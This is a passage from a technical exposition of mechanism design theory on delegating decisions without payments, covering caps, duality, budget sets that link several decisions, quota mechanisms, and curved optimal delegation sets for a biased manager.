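∫ V dμ_Q ≤ m·V(s\*) ≤ m·h(s\*) = m·U(s\*) = ∫ U dμ_Q.

The first inequality is the condition itself. The second holds because V lies below h and m is not negative. The candidate U equals h at s\*, and the last step holds because U is affine on Q. Where there is no s\*, the condition gives ∫ V dμ_Q ≤ 0 = ∫ U dμ_Q. Summing over all the regions shows that the rival gives the owner no more than U does.

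The cap on a single uniform decision passes easily. It pools the states from c = 1 − 2β to 1, which have a weight of 1 per unit of length and −β at the top, or β in total. On a line, it is enough to check the total, the weighted average, and the convex functions that are 0 up to some state t and then rise with slope 1. The integral of such a function is

(1 − t)²/2 − β(1 − t),

which is zero at t = 1 − 2β and never positive for higher t. So the weighted average is c, and the other inequalities hold too. In these few lines we have the result of Goltsman and colleagues that no lottery improves on the cap.

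Separate caps on two projects fail the optimality test. With β = 1/4 and a cap of 1/2 on each project, all states above 1/2 in both components form one pooling region, where the action is (1/2, 1/2). The interior of this region has weight 1/4, and its parts of the north and east edges have weight −1/8 each, so the total weight is zero. The test then requires every linear function to integrate to zero over the region against these weights, but s₁ integrates to −1/32.

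The owner can look for an improvement by finding a convex function with a positive integral over the region. One is −min(s₁, s₂), whose integral is 1/48. If she also forbids any pair of investments that adds up to more than 1 − ε, for some small ε, nearly every manager in this region keeps 1/2 in his better project and invests ε less in the other. This changes U by roughly ε times −min(s₁, s₂), plus a constant, so she gains about ε/48. The cut helps her because, when both states are above 1/2, her ideal investment in the weaker project averages only 5/12, less than the 1/2 he would otherwise invest.

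### Why an optimal mechanism must pass

The sufficiency argument compares mechanisms one region at a time. An optimal mechanism must also pass in every region, but this is less obvious, because an improvement in one region might not fit together with the rest of U. Kleiner proves it using a second optimisation problem, the *dual*, in which one looks for an upper limit on the owner's payoff.

Let μ stand for all the virtual weights together, and suppose γ is another set of weights, none of them negative, that lies above μ in the convex order. Then for every feasible U,

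∫ U dμ ≤ ∫ U dγ ≤ ∫ h dγ,

first because U is convex and then because it lies below h. No mechanism can therefore give the owner more than ∫ h dγ. The dual problem is to choose γ so that this limit is as low as possible.

For one uniform decision with β = 1/4, leave the weights below 1/2 as they are and replace all those from 1/2 upwards with a single weight of 1/4 at 1/2. The limit is then

∫ s²/2 ds from 0 to 1/2, plus ¼ · ⅛, or 1/48 + 1/32 = 5/96.

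The cap gives her exactly 5/96, so no mechanism can do better. Checking this γ is enough to verify that the cap is optimal.

Kleiner shows that the lowest limit always equals the highest payoff, so every optimal mechanism has a certificate of this kind. The equality follows from standard results on linear programs once U's domain, which includes impossible states, is restricted to a large enough bounded set. Those results require a convex function that lies strictly below h everywhere, and h − 1 is one.

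When the two values are equal, both inequalities above become equalities. So U equals h wherever γ has any weight, and U has the same integral under μ as under γ.

μ is the difference between its positive part μ⁺ and its negative part μ⁻. Since γ lies above μ⁺ − μ⁻ in the convex order, γ + μ⁻ lies above μ⁺, and neither of these contains negative weights. By a theorem of Strassen, we can therefore turn μ⁺ into γ + μ⁻ through a *mean-preserving spread*, which distributes the weight at each state over states whose average is the original state. In the example, the positive weight between 1/2 and 1 is uniform and totals 1/2. The spread moves half of it to 1/2 and half to 1, dividing the weight at each state so that the average stays the same. For instance, four-fifths of the weight at 0.6 goes to 1/2 and one-fifth goes to 1.

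Because U is convex, its value at a state is at most its average over the points to which the weight moves. The two integrals are equal, so equality must hold except on a negligible set of states. U is therefore affine across each spread, and no weight leaves its pooling region. Within each region, then, γ's weights lie above μ's in the convex order. But γ has weight only where U touches h, which happens in at most one state of the region. So γ's weights in the region must be either a point mass at s\* or zero, which is the condition in the theorem.

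### What the theorem takes from monopoly theory

Rochet and Choné had already used such spreads, which they called *sweeping*, to describe optimal pricing. Among buyers who choose the same product, the positive and negative weights have the same total and the same average, except for buyers who gain nothing from buying from the monopolist. If the totals differed, she could profit by slightly changing the product's price, and if the averages differed, by slightly changing its qualities.

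One worked example in *Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening* has buyers uniformly distributed over a square. In a comment on the paper, McCann and Zhang (2023) proved that the proposed solution is not self-consistent and indicated how to repair it. The sweeping conditions do not depend on this example.

Rochet and Choné relied on production costs that rise at an increasing rate. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, dropped production costs, which makes the seller's problem linear, like the owner's. They proved that a menu with finitely many options is optimal if and only if the weights satisfy a dominance condition within each group of buyers who choose the same option. If a buyer's values for two goods are independent and uniform, the first between 4 and 16 and the second between 4 and 7, the best menu has two offers. At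 a price of 8, the buyer gets the second good and a 50 per cent chance of the first, and at 12 he gets both.

The monopolist must keep her buyers' utility above a floor because they can refuse to buy, but the owner faces a ceiling on utility. In the problem of Daskalakis and colleagues, the weights in every group add up to zero, while in delegation a pooling region can have a positive total. The condition compares that total with a point mass where U meets h. The ceiling also makes duality easier to prove, because h − 1 satisfies the constraint strictly. Daskalakis and colleagues expected their problem to have no such function and needed a longer argument. Kleiner's theorem also covers infinite menus, such as a cap with every lower action allowed. Tokarski (2026), in *Targeting Without Transfers*, uses similar weights in another problem without payments, to find when equal budgets of artificial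 currency are the best way to allocate scarce goods.

### Intervals for a single decision

For one decision, the theorem reduces to a short list of inequalities. Suppose the owner lets the manager choose any action between a floor p and a cap c. By Kleiner's Corollary 1, this is optimal if and only if

- ν(s) ≥ 0 for every s from p to c;
- for every t ≥ c, the integral of (s − t) dμ over the states from t upwards is at most 0, and it equals 0 at t = c;
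- for every t ≤ p, the integral of (t − s) dμ over the states up to t is at most 0, and it equals 0 at t = p.

The integrals measure the effect of tilting U upwards from state t. With a constant bias β towards higher actions, the condition on the cap is that the average distance from t to the states above it must be at most β for every t above the cap, and exactly β when t is at the cap. The equality is the earlier formula, in which the best cap equals the average of the capped states minus β.

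These conditions are equivalent to those of Amador and Bagwell, although their version compares an interval only with deterministic mechanisms. Lotteries add no further requirement because a sure action can tilt U from any state that a lottery can. With β = 1/4 and a cap of 1/2, adding the sure investment 3/4 tilts U from state 5/8, where the manager becomes willing to switch to it. The coin flip with the same average tilts U from state 7/8. Both raise the slope by 1/4 and happen to lower the owner's payoff by the same amount, 3/512.

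Since the principal's payoff is linear in U, whether a tilt helps her depends only on the state where it starts. With quadratic losses, offering the sure action 2t − c produces a tilt that starts at t, so if no sure action above the cap helps her, no lottery will either.

Corollary 2 replaces the integrals with a condition on signs. If the virtual weights are nonnegative on some interval of states and nonpositive outside it, then some interval of actions, possibly a single action, is optimal. Corollary 3 applies this to a constant bias and a *log-concave* density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave. Examples include uniform densities and normal and exponential densities cut off at the ends. When f is log-concave, f′/f never rises with the state. Since ν/f = 1 + βf′/f, the virtual value can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. The weights at the two ends also fit the sign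 pattern in Corollary 2.

Suppose, for example, that large opportunities are rare and the density is 2(1 − s). The virtual value is 2(1 − s − β), which turns negative at s = 1 − β, but for β below 1/3 the best cap is 1 − 3β. In states between 1 − 3β and 1 − β, the manager doesn't get his ideal action even though the virtual value is positive, because the owner can hold down utility in the highest states only by pooling them with these.

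A density with two clusters of states is not log-concave. If it falls steeply after the first cluster, ν can be negative in the middle of the range and positive again at higher states. An interval that covers both clusters then fails the first condition.

### Convex delegation sets

With several decisions and quadratic losses, a manager who faces a delegation set A chooses the point of A closest to his state, which is unique if A is convex. If his state lies inside A, he chooses the state itself. Otherwise, provided the boundary is smooth, he chooses the boundary point where the line from his state meets the boundary at a right angle. The pooling regions are thus single states inside A and rays that leave A at right angles.

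Each ray is one-dimensional, so the one-decision conditions carry over. Corollary 4 applies to a closed convex set A of possible states with a nonempty interior and a smooth boundary. Delegating to A is optimal if and only if ν is nonnegative inside A and almost every ray meets two requirements. First, the ray's total weight must be nonnegative. Second, for every point t on the ray, the weighted integral of the distance from t, taken over the points beyond t, must be at most 0, and exactly 0 when t is the boundary point a.

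Here lotteries do matter for the "only if" part. If the inequality fails on a narrow bundle of rays, the owner wants to raise U only along those rays. She can do this by offering a lottery with enough risk to lower its plane until it rises above U only in a thin patch around them. A sure action's plane always touches h, so she can't lower it in this way. Corollary 4 therefore compares A with all mechanisms, and a set that fails the inequality may still be optimal among delegation sets.

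### A disk of states

Suppose the state s is uniform over the disk of radius 1 around the baseline, so its density is 1/π. The manager wants to move the two investments from the baseline to s. The owner wants to move them in the same direction but only a fraction λ of the distance, so her ideal action is λs, with λ between 0 and 1. Their disagreement grows with the distance of s from the baseline.

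Here w(s) = −(1 − λ)s/π. The divergence of s in the plane is 2, so

ν = (3 − 2λ)/π inside the disk, and ν = −(1 − λ)/π on the circle.

The interior has area π and the circle has length 2π, which gives a total of (3 − 2λ) − 2(1 − λ) = 1, as it should.

Since nothing changes when the disk rotates, the natural candidate is a smaller disk of radius r around the same centre. It pools the states on each line that runs outwards from distance r to distance 1. These lines fan out, and the thin wedge between two neighbouring ones has a width proportional to the distance ρ from the centre. Leaving out the common factor 1/π, the weights along a line are (3 − 2λ)ρ per unit of length, and −(1 − λ) at the end. The equality in Corollary 4 is therefore

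(3 − 2λ) ∫ (ρ − r)ρ dρ = (1 − λ)(1 − r), with the integral running from r to 1.

The integral equals (1 − r)²(2 + r)/6. Dividing both sides by 1 − r gives (3 − 2λ)(1 − r)(2 + r) = 6(1 − λ), and rearranging gives

3r(1 + r) = 2λ(1 + r + r²).

At λ = 1/2 this becomes 2r² + 2r = 1, so r = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37.

The remaining conditions also hold. The virtual value is positive inside the disk. For a starting point t > r, the integral in the corollary has the same sign as (3 − 2λ)(1 − t)(2 + t) − 6(1 − λ). This expression is zero at t = r and falls as t rises, so the inequalities hold. They also make the total weight on each line nonnegative. The small disk is therefore optimal among all mechanisms, including those with lotteries.

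Its radius follows the same principle as the cap on a single decision: r is the average of λρ, the distance the owner would like to move, over all the states further out than r. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in *Robust Delegation*, discuss this example for a manager with known preferences and give the radius as λ/(2 − λ) when states are uniform over the disk. But that formula solves r = λ(1 + r)/2, which treats the distance from the centre as uniform. If the state itself is uniform over the disk, larger distances are more likely, because there is more area further out, and the best radius is larger:

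| λ | Best radius, state uniform over the disk | λ/(2 − λ), distance uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.171 | 0.143 |
| 0.50 | 0.366 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.618 | 0.600 |
| 0.90 | 0.823 | 0.818 |

At λ = 1/2, the owner loses 0.0625 on average if she gives the manager full discretion, and the same amount if she keeps both investments at the baseline. She loses about 0.0045 with the best disk and about 0.0049 with a disk of radius 1/3. Either disk does far better than the two extremes because the manager and the owner agree completely on the direction in which to move, so she can let him choose the direction and limit only the distance.

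## Linking decisions through one budget

With a constant bias, the manager and the owner agree on how much more one project should get than another. Linking the projects through one budget lets the owner use this agreement, because the manager can get more for one project only by giving up something in the other, and his choice shows her which project matters more.

Many institutions link decisions through one budget. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, give the example of a grading curve, under which a lenient instructor can't give everybody an A and has to decide which students get one. In the United States, one federal programme limits a family to 60 months of cash assistance over a lifetime, so a month used now leaves one fewer for later.

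In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein study such trade-offs across many independent copies of the same decision, with one or more agents who each know their own preferences in every copy. The designer knows how often each preference is expected to occur and requires each agent's reports to match those frequencies. For example, an agent who is expected to find 30 per cent of the cases urgent must report exactly 30 per cent of them as urgent.

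As the number of copies grows, this *quota mechanism* comes arbitrarily close to any efficient rule. A rule is efficient if no other rule makes some agent better off on average without hurting another. With many copies, the true frequencies are probably close to the quota, so an agent can report honestly on nearly every copy. He also gains nothing by shuffling his reports among the copies. The other agents would face the same mix of reports and be no worse off, so the original rule would not have been efficient if the shuffle helped him.

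### From a list to a total

The owner can fix the two investment amounts in advance, like a grading curve, and let the manager decide which project gets which. Suppose the two states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The lower state averages 1/3 and the higher 2/3, so she permits one investment of 1/3 − β and one of 2/3 − β. The manager gives the larger investment to the project with the higher state, as she would. Her loss is the average of the variances of the lower and higher states. Both variances are 1/18, so she loses 1/18.

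If β is at least 1/2, separate delegation does worse. It fixes each investment at 1/2 − β, and, as in the single-decision case, she loses half the variance of a uniform state, or 1/24, on each project. Her total loss is 1/12.

The list of two investments lets the manager tell her which project is better, but not by how much. She can learn that too by fixing only the total. Suppose the investments miss her ideal amounts by x and y. Her loss is

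½(x² + y²) = ¼(x + y)² + ¼(x − y)²,

where the first term comes from the error in the total and the second from the error in the difference between the projects. The manager's loss splits in the same way. If she requires the investments to add up to 1 − 2β, he can only choose the difference, and he sets it to s₁ − s₂. That is also the difference she wants, since the common bias cancels out.

Only the error in the total is left. Her ideal total is s₁ + s₂ − 2β, so the size of the error is |s₁ + s₂ − 1|. Since s₁ + s₂ has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, her expected loss is ¼ · 1/6 = 1/24, half as much as under separate delegation. With fixed investments she loses another 1/24 from the error in the difference, because s₁ − s₂ also has variance 1/6.

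Neither figure depends on the bias β. The owner knows β and subtracts it when she sets the investments or their total, so a larger bias shifts the permitted actions and her ideal by the same amount. A larger bias would hurt her only if the manager could act on it, but he controls only the difference between the two investments, which the bias does not affect. With full discretion, he could act on the bias in both projects, and she would lose β², which is at least 1/4 here.

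The owner gives up any knowledge of how good the projects are overall. If β = 1/2, the total must be 0. In state (0.9, 0.2), the manager invests (0.35, −0.35), while the owner wants (0.4, −0.3). In state (0.9, 0.8), he invests (0.05, −0.05), while she wants (0.4, 0.3). He can tell her that the first project is slightly better than the second, but not that both are excellent, because he would claim that in every state if it got him a larger total.

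Capping the total at 1 − 2β has the same effect as fixing the total at that value. When β is at least 1/2, the cap is zero or negative, and the manager never wants a total below zero, so he always invests as much as the cap allows. A delegation set that caps a weighted sum of the actions is called a *budget set*, and here the two weights are equal.

### The weights, and many decisions

Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, extends the cap from one decision to several and finds that, with constant biases, the best rule may be a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions. The weights come from how the principal's payoff differs from the agent's.

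With the same bias β in every project, the owner's payoff was the manager's minus β times the total investment. If each project i has its own bias βᵢ, her payoff is his minus the sum of βᵢaᵢ, apart from terms that no rule can change. Once this sum is fixed, they rank the remaining options in the same order. The budget should therefore weight each decision by its bias, so that the ceiling limits the sum they disagree about.

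Suppose the bias is 0.3 in the first project and 0.1 in the second. The owner then caps 3a₁ + a₂, so a unit in the first project uses as much of the budget as three units in the second. When the ceiling binds, the manager picks the permitted point nearest to his preferred one. He therefore cuts the first investment by three times as much as the second, which is the proportion the owner would choose. With equal weights he would cut both by the same amount and leave the first project too large relative to the second. A project without bias has a weight of zero, so he may invest in it as he likes. If he wanted to invest less in some project than the owner does, its weight would be negative, and investing more there would allow him to invest more elsewhere.

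The ceiling acts like a per-unit charge that varies with the state. When it binds, the manager chooses s − λβ for some number λ, as if he had to pay λβᵢ for every unit in project i. At λ = 1, the charge is the one the owner would have imposed if payments had been possible, and he chooses her ideal in every project. With a fixed ceiling, λ is above 1 when the projects are unusually good, so he invests too little, and below 1 when they are unusually poor, so he invests too much.

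With many projects, λ is usually close to 1, because good and poor projects largely offset one another. For n independent uniform states with the same bias β, let the owner require the average investment to be 1/2 − β. The manager then misses her ideal in every project by the same amount, the difference between the average state and 1/2. This difference has variance 1/(12n). Adding half of it over n projects gives

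n · ½ · 1/(12n) = 1/24.

Her total loss is 1/24 regardless of the number of projects. With a hundred projects, that is 1/2400 per project, compared with 1/24 per project if she fixes every investment herself. She does nearly as well if she sets a full list of investment levels and lets the manager assign them to the projects. If the level for the project ranked i-th from the bottom is i/(n + 1) − β, the total loss is n/(12(n + 1)), which approaches 1/12 as n grows.

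Frankel finds that when there are many independent decisions, caps give the principal close to the first-best payoff, the one she would get if she knew the state, even if the biases aren't constant. With constant biases, this is because the weighted average of her ideal actions is probably close to its expected value. If she requires the manager's actions to have that expected average, some feasible actions are very close to her ideal ones, and the manager picks the feasible actions that are best for her because their interests no longer conflict. Frankel applies the theory to political delegation, capital investment, tariffs and the regulation of monopoly prices. In the last case, a ceiling on a weighted average of prices lets the firm raise one price if it lowers others.

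Independence matters for this result. If all the projects depended on the same underlying demand, their states would move together, and the average would stay uncertain however many projects there were. If the states were always equal, the manager would have no private information about how they differ, so fixing the total would leave the owner with the same loss as fixing every investment.

### When one ceiling is exactly optimal

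When there are only a few decisions, Kleiner's Corollary 5 gives a condition for a budget set to be optimal, assuming a constant bias and quadratic losses. The condition uses the lines through the set of states that run parallel to the bias vector β. With equal biases, s₁ − s₂ is constant on each line and only the total varies. Each line defines a one-decision problem whose bias is the length of β and whose states follow the distribution along that line. The condition is that a single ceiling on the weighted sum must provide the optimal cap on every line.

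To see why this is enough, suppose the owner could observe which line the state is on before choosing a rule. She would then only have to decide how far along the line to let the manager go. Actions off the line would hurt both of them by the same amount, so they would be no more useful to her than risk, which the one-decision theory already allows for. If the best rule on every line is the same ceiling, she would use that ceiling whichever line she observed. Knowing the line therefore would not help her, and no rule that works without this knowledge can do better than the ceiling.

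The condition is necessary by Corollary 4, which tests convex delegation sets along the rays that leave them at right angles. The boundary of the budget set is at right angles to the bias, so these rays all run parallel to the bias. With a constant bias, the virtual value inside the set of states is f + β·∇f, which depends on how the density f changes along the bias but not across it. Unlike the rays in the disk, parallel rays don't fan out, so the weights on each ray are the same as in the one-decision problem. If the ceiling is not the optimal cap on some bundle of neighbouring lines, the principal can improve on it there, if necessary by offering a lottery.

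Independent and identically distributed normal states satisfy this condition. Their joint density is equally spread in all directions around its centre, so the position along the bias has the same normal distribution on every line parallel to the bias. A cap is optimal on each line because normal densities are log-concave, and the cap is the same on every line because the distribution is the same. Frankel proved that a budget set is optimal in this case.

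Suppose both states have mean 0 and variance 1, and the bias β in each project is 1/√π, or about 0.564. As with a single decision, the best ceiling on the sum of the decisions equals the average of s₁ + s₂ over the states where the ceiling binds, minus the total bias 2β. When s₁ + s₂ is positive, its average is 2/√π, which equals 2β, so the best ceiling is 0.

| Rule | Owner's loss |
|---|---|
| Both investments fixed at −β | 1.000 |
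| Full discretion | 0.318 |
| A separate cap of 0.81 on each investment | 0.298 |
| A ceiling of 0 on the sum | 0.250 |

The separate caps improve her payoff by only about 0.02 over full discretion, while the ceiling on the sum improves it by more than three times as much. The ceiling also binds in half of all states, whereas each separate cap binds in only a fifth. She can be stricter about the total because limiting it does not distort the comparison between projects.

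The argument for a ceiling on the plain sum relies on the assumption that the distributions are identical. If the first state varied more than the second, a high s₁ − s₂ would suggest that s₁ is high, and so that the total is high. The best cap on the sum would then be higher on lines with a large s₁ − s₂, so a ceiling on the plain sum would no longer be optimal.

Corollary 6 gives another case, in which the bias is large and the density is log-concave and symmetric. For symmetry, the argument needs the density to stay the same when we reflect the states across some plane perpendicular to the bias (a line when there are two decisions). The reflection reverses each line parallel to the bias, so the average state on each of these lines lies on the plane.

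When the density along a line is log-concave, the average distance from a state to the states above it never grows as we move up the line, so it is largest at the bottom, where it equals the distance from the lowest state to the average state. If the bias is at least that large, the principal's best choice is a single action for the whole line, equal to the line's average state minus the bias. These actions all lie on a second plane, parallel to the first, so a single ceiling on the weighted sum produces all of them. The agent chooses a point on that plane but has no influence on the plane's position.

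The uniform square fits this description. Reflecting it across the line s₁ + s₂ = 1 leaves it unchanged, and the longest line parallel to the bias is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The diagonal's midpoint is 1/2 above its bottom end in each coordinate, so the bias is large enough exactly when β ≥ 1/2. The average total on every such line is 1, and subtracting 2β gives the ceiling found earlier. Therefore, 1/24 is the lowest loss that any mechanism can achieve, with or without lotteries.

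For β below 1/2, the longer lines need different ceilings from the shorter ones, so no budget set is optimal, and the best delegation set has a more complicated shape.

Adding a third uniform project also breaks the symmetry. Suppose one project should get 1/2 more than each of the other two. The possible states then run from (0, 0, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/2, 1), and their total averages 1.25. If instead two projects should each get 1/2 more than the third, the total averages 1.75. Whatever the bias, the owner would like to allow a larger total in the second case. A fixed total is therefore no longer exactly optimal, although she still loses only 1/24 by using one, as calculated above.

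### Quotas with finitely many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem describes the limit as the number of decisions grows, and it assumes that the designer knows the true frequencies. Real quotas cover a finite number of cases, and somebody has to estimate what the quota should be. Ball and Kattwinkel measure how many wrong decisions result from these two problems.

In one of their examples, an employee has several projects that could each use a resource, such as an intern. He values an intern on every project, but his manager wants to assign interns only where they are worth a lot. If she decided project by project, he would claim a high value every time. Under a quota, he gets a fixed number of interns and places them himself. Suppose that each project has an even chance of needing an intern, independently of the others, and that the quota is half the number of projects. With ten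 projects, he has five interns. If seven projects need one, two of those projects go without, and if only three do, two interns go where they aren't needed. The average share of wrong assignments falls from 25 per cent with two projects to about 12 per cent with ten and 4 per cent with a hundred.

With more than two possible decisions, the agent may react to a small mismatch with what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose a doctor can prescribe a weak, a medium or a strong painkiller, and the quota has one too few strong prescriptions and one too many weak ones. Giving the weak drug to a patient who needs the strong one might do serious harm. The doctor may prefer to make two mistakes instead of one, giving that patient the medium drug and giving the weak drug to someone who needs the medium one.

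Ball and Kattwinkel find how large such cascades can get by treating the agent's choice as a problem of *optimal transport*, which means finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The agent has to turn the true frequencies of cases into the frequencies that the quota requires. Their first theorem bounds the share of wrong decisions in terms of the distance between these two distributions. For a single agent, the bound holds for every possible list of cases, so the cases don't have to be independent. No other mechanism without payments offers a better guarantee, however it links the decisions.

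Averaging over the possible random cases gives a bound on the expected error. The bound falls as the number of decisions grows and rises with the number of types. If a doctor must divide three medications among 200 patients according to a quota, the expected share of patients who receive the wrong one is at most 10 per cent. Some error is unavoidable. Rafael Hortala-Vallve proved in 2010 that, for yes-or-no decisions without payments, if each agent's strategy must be best whatever the others' preferences are, a designer cannot carry out any nontrivial rule exactly with any finite number of copies of the decision.

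These guarantees concern the number of wrong decisions. That is a natural measure when choosing among three medications, but not when investments can take any value. When total investment is capped, nearly every investment is slightly wrong, yet the owner loses little. A quota may therefore be the best safeguard against mistaken prescriptions, while a budget, which restricts the manager less, is better for the owner.

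Ball and Kattwinkel also determine which rules a designer can approach as the number of decisions grows. The condition is *cyclical monotonicity*, which means that no group of types could gain, on average, by passing their outcomes around in a circle. An agent under a quota can always do this, because it leaves the frequencies unchanged, so linking cannot approach a rule that rewards it. The owner's ideal rule, s − β, meets the condition. If the states are 0.9 and 0.2 and the manager exchanges the two reports, his total loss rises by 0.49, whatever the bias. A rule is cyclically monotone exactly when a designer could implement it in a single decision by using payments. Linking many decisions can thus replace the charge of β per unit that the owner was not allowed to impose. If a rule violates the condition, linking cannot approach it even with payments.

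An error in the estimated frequencies persists as cases accumulate, but its effect is limited. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if a regulator underestimates the share of patients who need one of the three medications by one percentage point, a doctor with many patients will still prescribe the wrong drug to fewer than 2 per cent of them. For a regulator who knows nothing about the distribution, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, give conditions under which separate delegation offers the best guarantee.

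## Why the best delegation set can be curved and nonconvex

For two independent uniform projects with a bias of at least 1/2, the owner's best rule is to fix the total investment. When the bias is smaller, she would like the total to depend on how similar the projects are. Suppose again that she could observe the difference s₁ − s₂ before choosing a rule. If the projects differ by 1 − 2β or more, the best cap on the total is still 1 − 2β. If they differ by a smaller amount d, the best cap is 2 − 4β − d. With β = 1/4, the best cap rises from 0.5 for projects that differ by at least 0.5 to 1 for equally good ones.

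A single ceiling can't match all these caps, so constant biases are not enough to make Frankel's ceiling on a weighted average exactly optimal.

The owner also cannot offer the manager all the tailored caps at once. When the first project is the better one, and the investments differ by d and add up to 2 − 4β − d, the first investment is 1 − 2β, whatever d is. The tailored caps therefore trace out a vertical line, which is the separate cap on the first project. In state (0.8, 0.4), an owner who knew the difference would want the manager to choose (0.5, 0.1) on that line. But if the line is the boundary of what the manager may choose, he picks the nearest point, (0.5, 0.4), and reduces investment only in the better project.

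The position of the delegation set's boundary determines how much the manager has to cut, and its slope determines how he divides the cut between the projects. A boundary at 45 degrees makes him cut both equally, as the owner would, but it allows the same total however similar the projects are. A vertical boundary allows a larger total for similar projects but puts the whole cut on one of them. The best boundary is a compromise between these, and Kleiner finds it by applying the optimality test to thin bands of states.

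### Balancing a thin band

The problem is symmetric, so we can consider only states with s₁ > s₂ and reflect the result across the diagonal. A manager who can't have his ideal action picks the nearest permitted point, a. All the managers who choose a therefore lie on a segment that leaves the boundary at a right angle and ends on the east edge of the square, where s₁ = 1. The segment spans a horizontal distance D = 1 − a₁, so if its angle above the horizontal is θ, its length is L = D/cos θ.

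The virtual weights on this segment have to balance at a. To find them, we consider the thin band between two neighbouring segments and write κ for the rate at which θ increases per unit length of the boundary as we move up towards the diagonal. Relative to its width at the boundary, the band has width 1 + κρ at distance ρ. If κ is positive, the segments fan out and the boundary bulges outwards, as it does for the disk; if κ is negative, the segments converge and the boundary bends inwards.

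Interior states have a weight of 1 per unit of area, and the east edge has −β per unit of length. Because the band meets the edge at a slant, it covers a piece of the edge 1/cos θ times as long as the band is wide. The weights balance at a if

∫ ρ(1 + κρ) dρ = βL(1 + κL)/cos θ, with the integral running from 0 to L.

The left side is L²/2 + κL³/3. Dividing by L and multiplying by cos θ gives

D/2 + κLD/3 = β(1 + κL),

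and solving for κL gives

κL = 3(D − 2β) / (2(3β − D)).

D is below 3β everywhere on the optimal boundary, so κ has the same sign as D − 2β. The boundary bends inwards where a₁ is above the separate cap, 1 − 2β, and outwards where a₁ is below it.

A short step up the boundary raises D by sin θ and θ by κ, per unit of length. Dividing one by the other turns the balance condition into a differential equation for the angle:

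tan θ · dθ/dD = 3(D − 2β) / (2D(3β − D)).

Its solutions are

cos θ = K · D · √(3β − D),

where K is a constant. The height of the curve then follows from da₂/dD = cot θ, which adds a second constant.

The test's other conditions, besides balance, also hold here. The total weight in each band is positive. For any point t further out on the segment, the weighted integral of the distance beyond t is negative, because the negative weight is at the far end. Inside the boundary, every manager gets his ideal action and the virtual values are positive.

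### What fixes the two constants

One constant follows from the boundary's symmetry about the diagonal. A smooth boundary must cross the diagonal at a right angle, so θ = 45° there. A sharp outward corner is ruled out, although it would also be symmetric. It would pool a wedge of states, and the weights in that wedge balance only if the corner is 3β from both the north and east edges. At D = 3β, the formula for the curve gives cos θ = 0, so the segments just below the corner would be vertical and could never reach the east edge.

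The other constant comes from the states near (1, 0), where the first project is as good as it can be and the second as bad. Here the segments enter the square through the south edge, which has a positive weight of β per unit of length. Suppose a segment crosses that edge at distance ρ₀ from a. The balance condition becomes

∫ ρ(1 + κρ) dρ + βρ₀(1 + κρ₀)/sin θ = βL(1 + κL)/cos θ, with the integral running from ρ₀ to L.

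As we approach (1, 0), the part of the segment inside the square shrinks to nothing. Its interior weight becomes negligible, and its two ends are almost equally far from a. The weights can then balance only if the contributions of the two edges cancel, which requires sin θ = cos θ. So θ must be 45° at this end as well.

The equation with the extra term has no similarly simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. One guesses the action for state (1, 0), follows the boundary upwards, and adjusts the guess until the curve crosses the diagonal at a right angle. For β = 1/4, this gives roughly the following boundary:

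| Point on the boundary | Total investment | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, −0.20) | 0.59 | 45° |
| (0.61, 0) | 0.61 | 38° |
| (0.50, 0.16) | 0.66 | 33° |
| (0.36, 0.36) | 0.71 | 45° |

### The inward bend and the negative investments

The permitted total rises from 0.59 to 0.71 as the projects become more alike. The owner wants it to rise, but it rises by much less than it would if she could observe the difference between them. The total would stay constant along a 45-degree boundary, so the boundary must be steeper than that somewhere between its two ends. At both ends it is at exactly 45 degrees, so moving up from the lower end, it must first steepen and then flatten again. Where it steepens, it bends inwards, which makes the set nonconvex.

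The boundary of a convex set can't do this, because it can only become flatter as it rises on this side of the square. If it started and finished at 45 degrees, it would be straight throughout, which is the single ceiling already ruled out.

The lowest part of the boundary lies below zero in the second dimension. The manager sometimes chooses a point there, even though his ideal investments are never negative, because every permitted action without a negative investment is further from his ideal. In state (1, 0), for example, he wants (1, 0), the owner wants (0.75, −0.25), and he gets about (0.80, −0.20). He gives up some of the second project to keep more of the first. With β = 1/4, about 12 per cent of managers end up below the baseline in one of the two projects.

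The owner benefits because she wants less than the baseline in the second project whenever s₂ is below β. If she ruled out negative investments, the managers near (1, 0) would have to make their whole cut in the first project, which she values more. Her preference for less than the baseline appears in the optimality test as the positive weight on the south edge. That weight and the negative weight at the other end of the segment together push the balance point below the square.

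### A similar mistake in monopoly pricing

Segments at changing angles also arise in the pricing example that McCann and Zhang corrected. Rochet and Choné had proposed that the segments, each made up of buyers who choose the same product, are all parallel. But one quality of the product would then have to rise by at least 0.9 along a row of buyers over which it can rise by less than 0.6. The proposal fails because both the buyers' utility and its slope have to match at the boundary between buyers who share products and those who get their own, and they can't both match along the straight boundary it proposed.

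*The Monopolist's Free Boundary Problem in the Plane* (McCann, Rankin and Zhang, 2024) describes the solution for every such square, provided the solution is smooth enough. When all buyers care little about both qualities, no segments form. As the square moves towards higher tastes, segments at changing angles appear first, and parallel ones join them later. The parallel segments run across the diagonal, so buyers on the same segment get the same product whichever quality they care about more. In delegation, the segments near the diagonal run along it, because the owner wants to limit the total without losing the manager's information about the difference.

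### Every optimal mechanism makes the same choices

The curved set is optimal among all mechanisms, including those with lotteries. Kleiner also shows that every optimal mechanism in this example assigns a sure action to almost every state, so the owner can't do as well with a rule that relies on lotteries.

Suppose a rival rule gives the owner the same payoff, and let V be the manager's indirect utility under it. All the inequalities that prove the curved rule optimal must hold as equalities for V. Since the total weight in each band is positive, V must equal the full-discretion payoff h at every action a that some manager chooses from the curved set. A manager whose ideal action is a can get that payoff only by receiving a with certainty. The rival rule must therefore also offer all of these actions, so V is at least as high as U in every state.

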